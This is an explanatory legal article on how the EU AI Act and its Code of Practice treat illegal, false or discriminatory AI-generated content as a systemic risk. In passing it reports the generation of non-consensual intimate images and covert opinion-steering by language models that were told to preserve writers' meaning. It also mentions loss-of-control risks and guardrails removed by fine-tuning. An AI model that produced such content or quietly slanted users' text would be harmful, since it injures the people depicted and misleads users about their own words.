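# Illegal, false or discriminatory content as a systemic risk under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act

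## What Recital 110 says and what legal weight it has

Recital 110 is a paragraph in the preamble to the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI across the European Union (EU). It gives examples of the "systemic risks" that general-purpose AI models could pose. These are models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that can competently do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. One of the recital's examples is "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the phrase bears on what they must look for. How much it adds to their duties depends on the Act's articles and on the limited legal force of recitals in EU law.

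### The Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU added them because generative AI spread after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of a "model with systemic risk" have further duties.

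*Article 51*, in the European Commission's current edition of the Act, classes a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). That count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to the Commission's text of *Recital 111*, which treats computation as one approximation of a model's capabilities. Providers can contest the presumption, but to succeed they must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes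 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The computation threshold does not depend on content, so a model can cross it without ever having produced unlawful text.

Content becomes relevant at the next step, in the duties under *Article 55*. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must track and report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Under Article 55(1)(b), they must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that arise from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

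These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that interprets "systemic risk" too narrowly therefore now risks a fine.

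### The definition of systemic risk

*Article 3* in the European Commission's text of the Act, which lists 68 definitions, sets the boundary. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models on record, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Article 3(65) gives a definition of systemic risk with three elements.

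1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It must have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the chain that runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it.

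The second element was stricter in an earlier version. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating draft from the last days of the talks on the Act, required a significant market impact due to reach "and with" negative effects on health, safety, rights or society. The final text has "or due to" in place of "and with", so reach alone can now establish the market impact, as can harm to fundamental rights without unusual reach. This makes it easier to fit content into the second element but not the first. The main dispute about the phrase in Recital 110 concerns the first element, and is over whether false or discriminatory output is "specific to" the most advanced capabilities.

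The third element makes scale part of the legal definition. In its Q&A on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. This fairly summarises Article 3(65), though Recital 110 does not contain the words "large-scale".

### The wording of the recital

In the European Commission's edition, Recital 110 consists of three long sentences. The first lists systemic risks that general-purpose models "could pose" and introduces the list with "include, but are not limited to". One item covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. Another covers democratic processes and public and economic security. Both begin with "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The content item reads only "the dissemination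 of illegal, false, or discriminatory content", without that qualifier.

The recital's mention of illegal, false or discriminatory content is best read as naming a subject for providers to investigate, with the definitions in Article 3 determining whether the spread of such content amounts to a systemic risk. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so content that harms nobody poses no risk in the Act's sense. Article 3(65) also requires that the risk can spread at scale. These definitions rule out a literal reading of the recital, under which any spread of such content would be a systemic risk, even a single harmless false answer that one user forwards to another.

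Recital 110 lists the "dissemination" of illegal, false or discriminatory content, although people, websites and social networks do most of the spreading once a language model has generated the text. The word suggests that the drafters had in mind what happens to a model's output after it leaves the model.

According to the second sentence, systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach" and can arise at any point in a model's life. They are also influenced by misuse, reliability, fairness, security, access to tools, how a company releases the model and how easily its guardrails can be removed, among other factors. Several of these bear directly on illegal, false or discriminatory content. An unreliable model produces more falsehoods, an unfair one produces more discriminatory output, and one without guardrails more readily helps someone who wants illegal material. Reach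 matters because a single piece of bad content usually does little damage. A mistaken answer about voting rules becomes a more serious problem when a model gives it to millions of people.

The third sentence reports the risks that "international approaches" had identified by then, and much of it follows the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code of October 2023. Both texts list chemical and biological risks, self-replicating models, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". Two of the borrowed items concern content: harmful bias and discrimination, and the facilitation of disinformation with threats to democratic values and human rights. These partly overlap with the first sentence. Disinformation normally implies an intent to deceive, which "false" content does not require, and bias can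 appear in a loan decision as well as in a text. Next to bias, the G7 code also listed the violation of "applicable legal frameworks", the closest equivalent to "illegal", but the recital omits those words.

### Where the phrase came from

Nothing in the G7 code corresponds to "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", so the drafters of the Act either took the phrase from another source or wrote it themselves. The phrase was in the text by 6 December 2023, the file date of the European Commission compromise proposal and the day negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, began their final round of talks with the Commission. The draft marks its changes against an earlier Commission proposal but does not name a drafter, so it does not show which person or institution introduced the phrase.

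The draft referred to "illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content". The words "otherwise harmful" were gone by the time the co-legislators signed the Act on 13 June 2024 (the date in European Sources Online's chronology). They were most likely removed in January 2024, when, according to a note of the Council of the EU, the two institutions did further technical work to align the recitals with the articles they had agreed in December. "Otherwise harmful" implied that the illegal, false and discriminatory content was harmful. As a side effect of the cut, the item no longer refers to harm, and false content as such appears on a list that begins with major accidents.

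### Illegal, false, discriminatory

The word "or" means that content needs only one of the three qualities. A fabricated crime statistic about an ethnic group, published to stir up hatred, could have all three. The adjectives differ greatly in legal status, and none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers them.

"Illegal" is the most clearly defined of the three terms. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Recital 110 does not refer to that definition, but it is the obvious one to borrow, and the negotiators of the AI Act were content to leave questions of legality to other laws. A negotiating document of the Council of the EU (2023) includes a draft recital under which a label marking content as AI-generated should not influence a decision about whether the content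 is illegal. The drawback of the DSA's definition is that what counts as illegal varies between member states. Germany makes it a crime to display a swastika in public outside settings such as teaching and art, and some other member states have no such ban. A provider that offers one model throughout the EU therefore faces 27 bodies of national law as well as EU law. Content can also be illegal without being false or discriminatory, such as a chapter of a recent novel that a model reproduces word for word and a website posts without a licence.

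Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, can help define "discriminatory", as can the directives that apply the principle to employment and to access to goods and services. Those laws mostly concern how employers, sellers and public bodies treat people, so they fit a biased hiring tool better than a paragraph of text. A recital on bias in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by which the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, refers to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". Recital 110 has no such limit, so it leaves room for content that is discriminatory but lawful. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) includes widespread stereotyping and misrepresentation of social groups among its illustrations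 of systemic risk. An image generator that draws a man nearly every time a user asks for a surgeon would be an example, because the problem is the pattern across thousands of pictures, even though each one is lawful and asserts nothing untrue.

"False" is the hardest of the three adjectives to interpret, because EU law has no general definition of false content and no general ban on it. Falsehood is unlawful only in particular settings, such as defamation, fraud or misleading advertising. The closest term in the AI Act is "deep fake", in Article 3(60), which covers image, audio and video that would wrongly seem authentic. It leaves out text, the main output of a chatbot. On its face, "false" covers deliberate propaganda, honest error, satire and hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that a model presents as fact. A chatbot that dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1658 instead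 of 1648 has produced content that is false but legal and inoffensive. Uuk and colleagues cite a more serious case from the earlier literature, in which there is so much false or manipulative material that people can no longer tell what to trust. The adjective applies to both cases, and only the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which requires market impact and scale, separates them.

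### What a recital can do

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the first article of an EU law, in which the legislators give their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own, as the European Court of Justice held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005). A German company had received an export refund for cheese. Customs officials later demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing, and a recital in the refund regulation stated that refunds were calculated for products intended for direct consumption. The Court held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on one to depart from a law's provisions or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The exporter could keep its refund if the cheese matched one of the product codes in the regulation's annex.

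In *FT v DW* (2023), a later European Court of Justice case, a patient who suspected errors in his treatment asked his dentist for a free copy of his medical records, which he wanted for a liability claim. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to their data, but one of its recitals seemed to narrow that right by explaining it as a means to know about the processing and check that it is lawful. According to the court's summary, *FT (Copies of medical records)* (2023), the patient was entitled to the free copy even though his purpose was not among those in the preamble.

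Under this case law, the Commission could not fine a provider for "breaching Recital 110". It would have to prove a breach of Article 55, which would require showing a risk that meets all three elements of Article 3(65). If a content risk plainly fails one of them, the recital cannot make it a systemic risk. The recital's list of illegal, false or discriminatory content is also not exhaustive, so lawful, accurate and non-discriminatory material that encourages self-harm could also be a systemic risk if it met the definition.

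The recital matters most where the article is vague. Phrases such as "fundamental rights" and "the society as a whole" can be read broadly or narrowly, and a court choosing between those readings could cite Recital 110 as evidence that the legislators thought the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content could be a systemic risk. The recital would therefore weaken a provider's argument that content can never be a systemic risk. A provider would have a much stronger argument if it claimed that a particular content risk is no more serious in an advanced model than in a less advanced one, because that argument rests on the wording of the article.

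When the European Parliament and Council wanted a binding rule about content, they used the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 to amend Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, meaning sexual or intimate images of a real person made without consent. It covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers have not put reasonable safeguards in place. The ban applies whether or not the underlying model has high-impact capabilities, so enforcing it does not require proof of a systemic risk.

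## How the guidelines and the Code of Practice took up the phrase

The Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, explain which models and companies fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They do not mention Recital 110. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July, is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with those rules. It sets out what providers should do about risk and lists illegal and false content among the examples they must draw on, but each provider decides whether its own model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

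### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the interpretation of the Act on which the Commission bases its enforcement, although only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cite at least ten recitals, including 109 and 111, but not Recital 110, and they do not discuss illegal, false or discriminatory content. The part on systemic risk quotes the definition in Article 3(65) and then covers computing power, notification deadlines and the procedure for contesting a classification. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines mentions neither the recital nor content risks.

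The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wrote in a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the list of systemic risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". It reasoned that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The list stayed in the Code. It still indirectly affects providers that have not signed, because the Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

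Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the guidelines, which cover providers that contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities, affect content risks without mentioning them. If the Commission accepts that a model lacks these capabilities, it treats the model as free of systemic risk. The evidence it asks for consists of benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and types of input and output. It does not include how often the model invents facts or produces racist text. A model well behind the frontier could therefore avoid the extra duties while producing a great deal of false content, unless the Commission designated it because of its impact.

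The Commission does not explain how to tell which risks of a more capable model are "specific to" its high-impact capabilities, and this is the harder problem for illegal, false or discriminatory content.

In the Commission's view, an image generator does not escape classification just because its provider's filters already block unlawful pictures, since a model that needs filters still poses the systemic risk. The filters can, however, help the provider meet its duty to reduce that risk.

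The guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model, since Recital 110 lists the removal of guardrails among the factors that influence risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats such a person as the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a downloadable model until it stops refusing to make sexual images of real people takes far less, so whoever does it will normally have no duties as a model provider. Under these rules, the company that released a model remains responsible if it is too easy to alter.

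The AI Office could also learn of content through the duty to report "serious incidents". The Act defines that term for AI systems, and the AI Office uses the events listed in the definition for models too. They include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a malfunction that led to unlawful discrimination could qualify.

The Commission also paraphrased Recital 110 in its general questions and answers on these models. In the text that the website IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced in November 2024, the examples of systemic risk include "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale (Recital 110)". This is narrower than the recital's "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" because it omits "illegal", replaces "false" with "disinformation", and adds "harmful" and "at scale". The paraphrase is closer to the recital's last sentence, which mentions harmful bias and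 disinformation, than to the phrase about content. It also resembles the first draft of the Code of Practice, published the same month.

### Three drafts and a final text

Independent experts selected by the AI Office wrote the Code, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society commented on it. The list of risks that every signatory must assess initially included discrimination and misinformation, but the experts removed both as they shortened the list over eight months.

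The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), of 14 November 2024, listed six risks for signatories to treat as systemic:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the automated use of models for AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

The item on discrimination covered only illegal discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies". The item on persuasion included large-scale disinformation and misinformation, with risks to democratic values and human rights. Because misinformation does not require an intent to deceive, a chatbot's errors about an election could have counted if they were widespread enough. The experts had not yet decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and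 they put the question to readers.

The second draft, of 19 December 2024, had two lists of risks. Signatories had to treat the five "selected" risks as systemic, and these still included large-scale illegal discrimination. They only had to consider the "additional" risks, which included "the generation and spread of illegal or otherwise harmful content". That item named child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples, which answered the experts' open question. It also brought back the words "otherwise harmful", which the legislators had cut from Recital 110.

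The compulsory items had become narrower too. The examples of discrimination now concerned automated decisions about large numbers of people, and products that inherit a model's discriminatory patterns. Notes to the discrimination item excluded lawful expression and intentional misuse. The item would have covered a model that marked down applicants of one ethnic origin for thousands of employers, but not a user's request for racist propaganda. The item on manipulation no longer mentioned misinformation. Its examples were election interference and "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns". The draft kept hallucination only as a tendency of models that might contribute to some other risk.

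The experts also published the considerations behind their selection. Some came from the legal definition, and others concerned how fast a harm can occur and whether it is reversible. The experts also considered whether a model provider can meaningfully assess the risk, which is difficult when the damage depends on what users and websites do with a text or picture.

The third draft of the Code, of 11 March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. Four risks stayed compulsory: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to an extract in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the optional list also included risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and a risk from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".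 Two of the recital's three adjectives, "illegal" and "false", were now in the Code, but only as options. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), gives the list's heading as "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would select the risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the risks to fundamental rights in Recital 110 had become optional.

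The final text kept the same four compulsory risks and made the rest of the list somewhat firmer. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers systemic risk in its Safety and Security Chapter, under which signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they look for such risks and must describe to the AI Office how they carried out the search. A signatory can still conclude that illegal or false content is not a systemic risk of its model, but it cannot ignore the subject.

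### Where the recital's words ended up

The recital's wording is spread across separate parts of the Chapter's first appendix, which cover examples of risk, sources of risk and risks that providers must assess.

| Word in Recital 110 | Examples to draw on (Appendix 1.1) | Sources of risk (Appendix 1.3) | Compulsory risks (Appendix 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | "Illegal" content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | "Lawlessness" | No general item |
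| False | "False" content | Tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure sources | Harmful manipulation, if the falsehood is part of a strategic effort |
| Discriminatory | "Hateful" content; risks to non-discrimination | Discriminatory bias | Harmful manipulation, if it exploits protected characteristics |
| Dissemination | No direct equivalent | Number of users, scalability, release strategy | Harmful manipulation, if it targets large populations |

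The experts carried "illegal" and "false" over into the list of content, but not "discriminatory". "Hateful" covers part of its meaning, and the separate item on non-discrimination covers more. For example, an image generator that nearly always draws surgeons as men produces nothing hateful, but a provider could still list the pattern as a risk to non-discrimination.

The Chapter uses "lawlessness" to mean that a model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. This definition fits an AI agent that breaks the law while carrying out a task better than it fits a defamatory paragraph. Lawlessness, hallucination and bias are sources of risk for a provider to examine when it analyses a possible harm. A signatory's finding that its model hallucinates is therefore not by itself a finding of systemic risk.

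Of the risks that the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess, only harmful manipulation comes close to the recital's phrase. The Code defines it as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A political group that used a model to send each voter a different false story about a candidate would fall within this definition. A chatbot that mistakenly gave thousands of people the wrong polling date would not, because the distortion would not be strategic. The definition is broader than the recital in one respect, since it covers persuasion and personalised targeting, which can distort behaviour without any false statement.

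### A worked example: realistic images of real people

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, so the law presumes it has high-impact capabilities. The model writes text and code and can make realistic pictures of a real person from a single photograph. The company has signed the Safety and Security Chapter and plans to release the model in the EU through its own app and to outside developers.

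Under Measure 2.1 of the Chapter, the company must assess the four compulsory risks and follow three steps to search for other systemic risks.

The company begins by listing risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. Non-consensual intimate images belong on the list because they are among the Chapter's examples. The company must also take into account information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office. If people had already used a competitor's image generator to make such images, the company could hardly leave them out. Fake photographs of politicians would go on the list as false content, and the company would also have to consider them under harmful manipulation.

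Next, the company analyses each item. The Chapter gives three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, which restate Article 3(65). Intimate images plausibly have the required significant impact on the Union market, because they violate the privacy and dignity of the people they depict, which are fundamental rights. The harm can also spread at scale across the value chain if hundreds of apps run on the model.

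It is much less clear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The company could say no, because far smaller image generators already produce fake nudes. It could also say yes, if its model can make a convincing picture from one holiday photograph and a plain request, while weaker tools need skill and several attempts. Neither answer is unreasonable, and the Chapter has no test for how much worse an advanced model must make a problem before the risk counts as "specific".

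Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the analysis. For intimate images, they might come out as follows:

- **Capability-dependent:** partly. Better models make more convincing pictures, but the gain shrinks once viewers can no longer tell that a picture is fake.
- **Reach-dependent:** yes, because more users mean more potential abusers.
- **High velocity:** yes. A picture can go round a workplace within an hour, before any moderator sees it.
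- **Compounding or cascading:** uncertain. Blackmail may follow, but the Chapter has in mind chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** yes, since copies survive after a website deletes the original.
- **Asymmetric impact:** yes, because one user can harm many people.

Most of these point towards a systemic risk, but the Chapter does not set a number that a risk must reach. They also cannot easily make up for a missing essential characteristic, since the essential characteristics come from the Act itself. The company would also look at sources of risk, such as the model's ability to handle images, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

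The company makes the final decision. No outside body has to approve the result before release, so two careful companies with nearly identical models could reach opposite conclusions. The Chapter limits this freedom a little by requiring signatories, in cases of doubt, to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk. Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

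### What follows from the decision

If the company identifies intimate images as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur. One might involve a user who uploads a former partner's photograph to an app built on the model. The company then gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Some tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and generally give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

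The company must also state in advance what level of risk it would accept. For the four compulsory risks, signatories must define tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. That helps here because the model can already make the images, so a limit on how often it complies with abusive requests in testing would be more informative than a higher capability tier. Any criterion must include a safety margin.

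If the risk is above the limit, the company may not proceed until it has brought the risk down. It could remove sexual images from the training data, filter requests and outputs, train the model to refuse, or at first give access only to vetted users. The safeguards must also withstand attempts to get round them, including by fine-tuning. This partly makes up for the guidelines' light treatment of those who modify models, because the original provider has to anticipate what they will do.

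If the company decides that a risk is not systemic, the Code requires none of these steps for it. The company must still describe its search in the Model Report, the document that signatories send to the AI Office before they release a model. It must also watch for serious incidents, which could later put the risk back on the list. Other legal rules still apply, including the Act's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

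The European Commission can challenge the company's conclusion that the risk is not systemic, and it can demand information and require safeguards or a recall. For signatories, however, it intends to concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code, and a company that carried out all three steps in good faith has adhered to it even if it reached that conclusion. Because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, the Commission could still overturn the conclusion, but it would have to show under Article 55 that the risk was systemic. That would again raise the question of what is specific to high-impact capabilities.

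## Whether such content is a systemic risk of the model

Under the Code, each provider decides whether illegal, false or discriminatory content is a systemic risk of its model. Providers must always assess such content if the Act is interpreted broadly, but on a narrow interpretation Article 55 covers only dangers that the most advanced models create or greatly increase. The wording of Article 3(65) favours the narrow interpretation, although some of this content can still qualify as a systemic risk under that interpretation.

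### The two positions

Supporters of the broad interpretation point out that Recital 110 lists this content and that the harm is already happening. In CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counts non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material and biased outputs among harms that are "already well established". The groups feared that if providers could choose which of these risks to assess, outside evaluators would examine only the chosen ones. CDT (2024) had complained that the first draft of the Code neglected such harms in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

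Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the same draft by a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, adds that much of the danger is unintentional. Companies may put immature AI into critical services on a huge scale. For instance, if a model misread claimants' files throughout a welfare system, thousands of people could lose benefits even if no one misused the model.

The final Code requires signatories to consider such content, which partly meets these objections. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, still find it uncertain whether providers will examine discrimination and hallucinations in practice, because the Code focuses on its four compulsory risks.

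The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* took the narrow position. In an accompanying statement, they wrote that the "core component" of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to such risks.

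There is also a practical argument for the narrow position, which CDT reports in order to dispute. It holds that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with them. "The polls close at six" may be true in one town and false in the next, and an invented quotation may be satire on one website and fraud on another. The model's developer usually sees none of this context. Hugging Face, despite its wider view of which harms matter, considered persuasion too dependent on context to evaluate meaningfully at the level of the model, and had similar doubts about discrimination.

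Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that industry strongly opposed strict measures on risk and that too broad a definition could burden even developers of low-risk models. They still want the AI Office to add discrimination to the Code's list of risks when it revises the text.

CDT replies that risks to rights also depend on how developers train and fine-tune a model, and that the Act makes developers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties others have. Leaving content to product makers is also a problem because the Act imposes few duties on most of them. Many chatbots fall outside its "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, so they escape its main rules for products. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this a regulatory blind spot because the law recognises the danger in the model but barely regulates the ordinary product through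 which it reaches people.

### Three readings of "specific"

Much of the dispute is about the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read this requirement.

- **Category:** the type of risk must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Almost nothing passes this test, because older models can already give some help with disinformation, cyberattacks and even bioterrorism.
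- **Level:** the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A risk that is high but roughly equal in both does not qualify.
- **Presence:** the risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text or generating images, even if weaker models have it too.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk, since probability and severity are matters of degree. It also fits Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. The presence reading fits the Act less well, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power. Those measures would make little sense if the ordinary ability to write a paragraph were enough.

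The choice of reading changes the result for each kind of content, assuming that it meets the rest of the definition:

| Reading | Illegal content, such as fake intimate images | False content | Discriminatory content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | No, because older models produce it | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Level | Only if advanced models make the harm significantly worse | Doubtful for ordinary errors, more plausible for persuasive falsehoods | Disputed, because the evidence on bias is mixed |
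| Presence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conclusion weakens the broad position as an account of the present law, since it comes from scholars who sympathise with that position. They mainly propose changing the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and then deciding separately which providers should have duties. This would also remove an oddity of the current definition, under which a model can lose its classification because competitors have released better ones, even though its own users and risks have not changed.

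### Fewer errors, more users

The level reading is hard to apply because a more advanced model can have a lower error rate and still produce more false answers. Suppose an older model gives one answer to each of 2 million people and 8% of the answers are false, which makes 160,000 false answers. If a more advanced model gives one answer to each of 100 million people and 3% are false, that makes 3 million false answers, almost 19 times as many.

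The false answers are not a systemic risk on the category reading, since both models produce them. They can be one on the presence reading, because they come from the advanced model's ability to answer questions. The result on the level reading depends on whether one compares the risk per answer, which has fallen, or the total risk, which has risen.

Reach alone should not be enough to prove specificity. Comparing totals seems natural because the same passage of Recital 110 mentions reach, but in this example the total grows only because the number of users does. If the older model had served the same 100 million people, it would have given 8 million false answers, 5 million more than the better model. Article 3(65) also deals with reach separately, as one way of showing an impact on the Union market. If reach could prove specificity too, the first element of the definition would add very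 little.

Greater capability can still make false answers more dangerous if people trust a better model more. Suppose users act on one in ten of the older model's false answers but on half of the advanced model's, because these are fluent and come with plausible sources. Users then act on false information in 0.8% of all answers from the older model (8% × 10%) and 1.5% from the advanced one (3% × 50%). The risk per answer nearly doubles despite the lower error rate, because the model itself is more convincing. At these error rates, the advanced model is more dangerous per answer whenever users are more than 2.7 times as likely to act on its mistakes, if each mistake does equal damage.

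Hacker and colleagues see this extra persuasiveness as at best a "narrow road" for hallucinations to qualify as a systemic risk. They more readily accept discrimination as one, partly because advanced models have wider uses. That is hard to reconcile with their treatment of hallucinations, since wider use multiplies false answers as well as biased ones.

### Evidence on the different kinds of content

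For illegal content, the clearest cases involve sexual images. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification" with image models well behind the frontier, and the large-scale production of non-consensual intimate images by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The first case counts against specificity. The second shows how much damage a model can do once a platform integrates it, but not that a weaker image generator would have done less there.

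The research on discriminatory content that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Some of it found that larger models with suitable training show less explicit bias, which appears in direct statements. Other work found that implicit bias, which appears in associations and choices, grew with size in the Llama and OpenAI model families. A 2024 comparison of many models concluded that greater scale does not guarantee fairness. A provider would therefore need results for its own model and for weaker ones to say whether discrimination passes the level test.

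Uuk and colleagues include structural discrimination among the 13 categories of systemic risk they drew from 86 papers. But they treat systemic risks as large-scale threats to societies or economies, so their list does not show whether a risk is specific to advanced models.

More recent evidence concerns political slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. All the models nudged opinions in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control. The slant was largely similar across families, and several of the models were small, so it does not seem to require frontier capabilities. A slanted post may be lawful, accurate and non-discriminatory. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt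 that the slant would count as a systemic risk, although in their simulations of social networks the shift in average opinion reached 8.9 times the initial bias.

Their test of a feature on X supports the argument about products. They had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's comments backed the pro-life posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed X's one-sentence instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The slant thus came largely from X's instruction, and a test of the model without it would have missed the slant.

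The error rates that Hacker and colleagues cite for false content mostly come from models that are now old. In a 2024 study of references for systematic reviews, GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. A 2025 study put the rates for specialised legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters at 17% and 33%. Hacker and colleagues also cite research showing that hallucinations became rarer with larger and newer models. This improvement counts against treating ordinary errors as a risk specific to advanced models. To test whether more convincing errors offset the improvement, a provider would have to compare how often users act on false answers from stronger and weaker models.

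### Whether the definition is too vague

Some critics object to the concept of systemic risk itself. Carey argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a stable part of the law instead of resolving it. The thresholds rely on past models, so they give little guidance about future ones. The definition also lets the companies that create the risk largely decide what counts as systemic, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure. A company can count how often its model completes a hacking exercise, but it has no comparable measure of the damage from a million stereotyped pictures.

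A related complaint is that the definition is circular. Lee and Chaudhry (2024) observed in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that it appears so at first glance, because it explains high-risk models by the "high-impact" capabilities that produce significant impacts. The complaint is only partly fair, because evaluators can test how a model compares with the most advanced models. The real gap is that neither the definition nor the Code specifies how much worse an advanced model must be than a weaker one.

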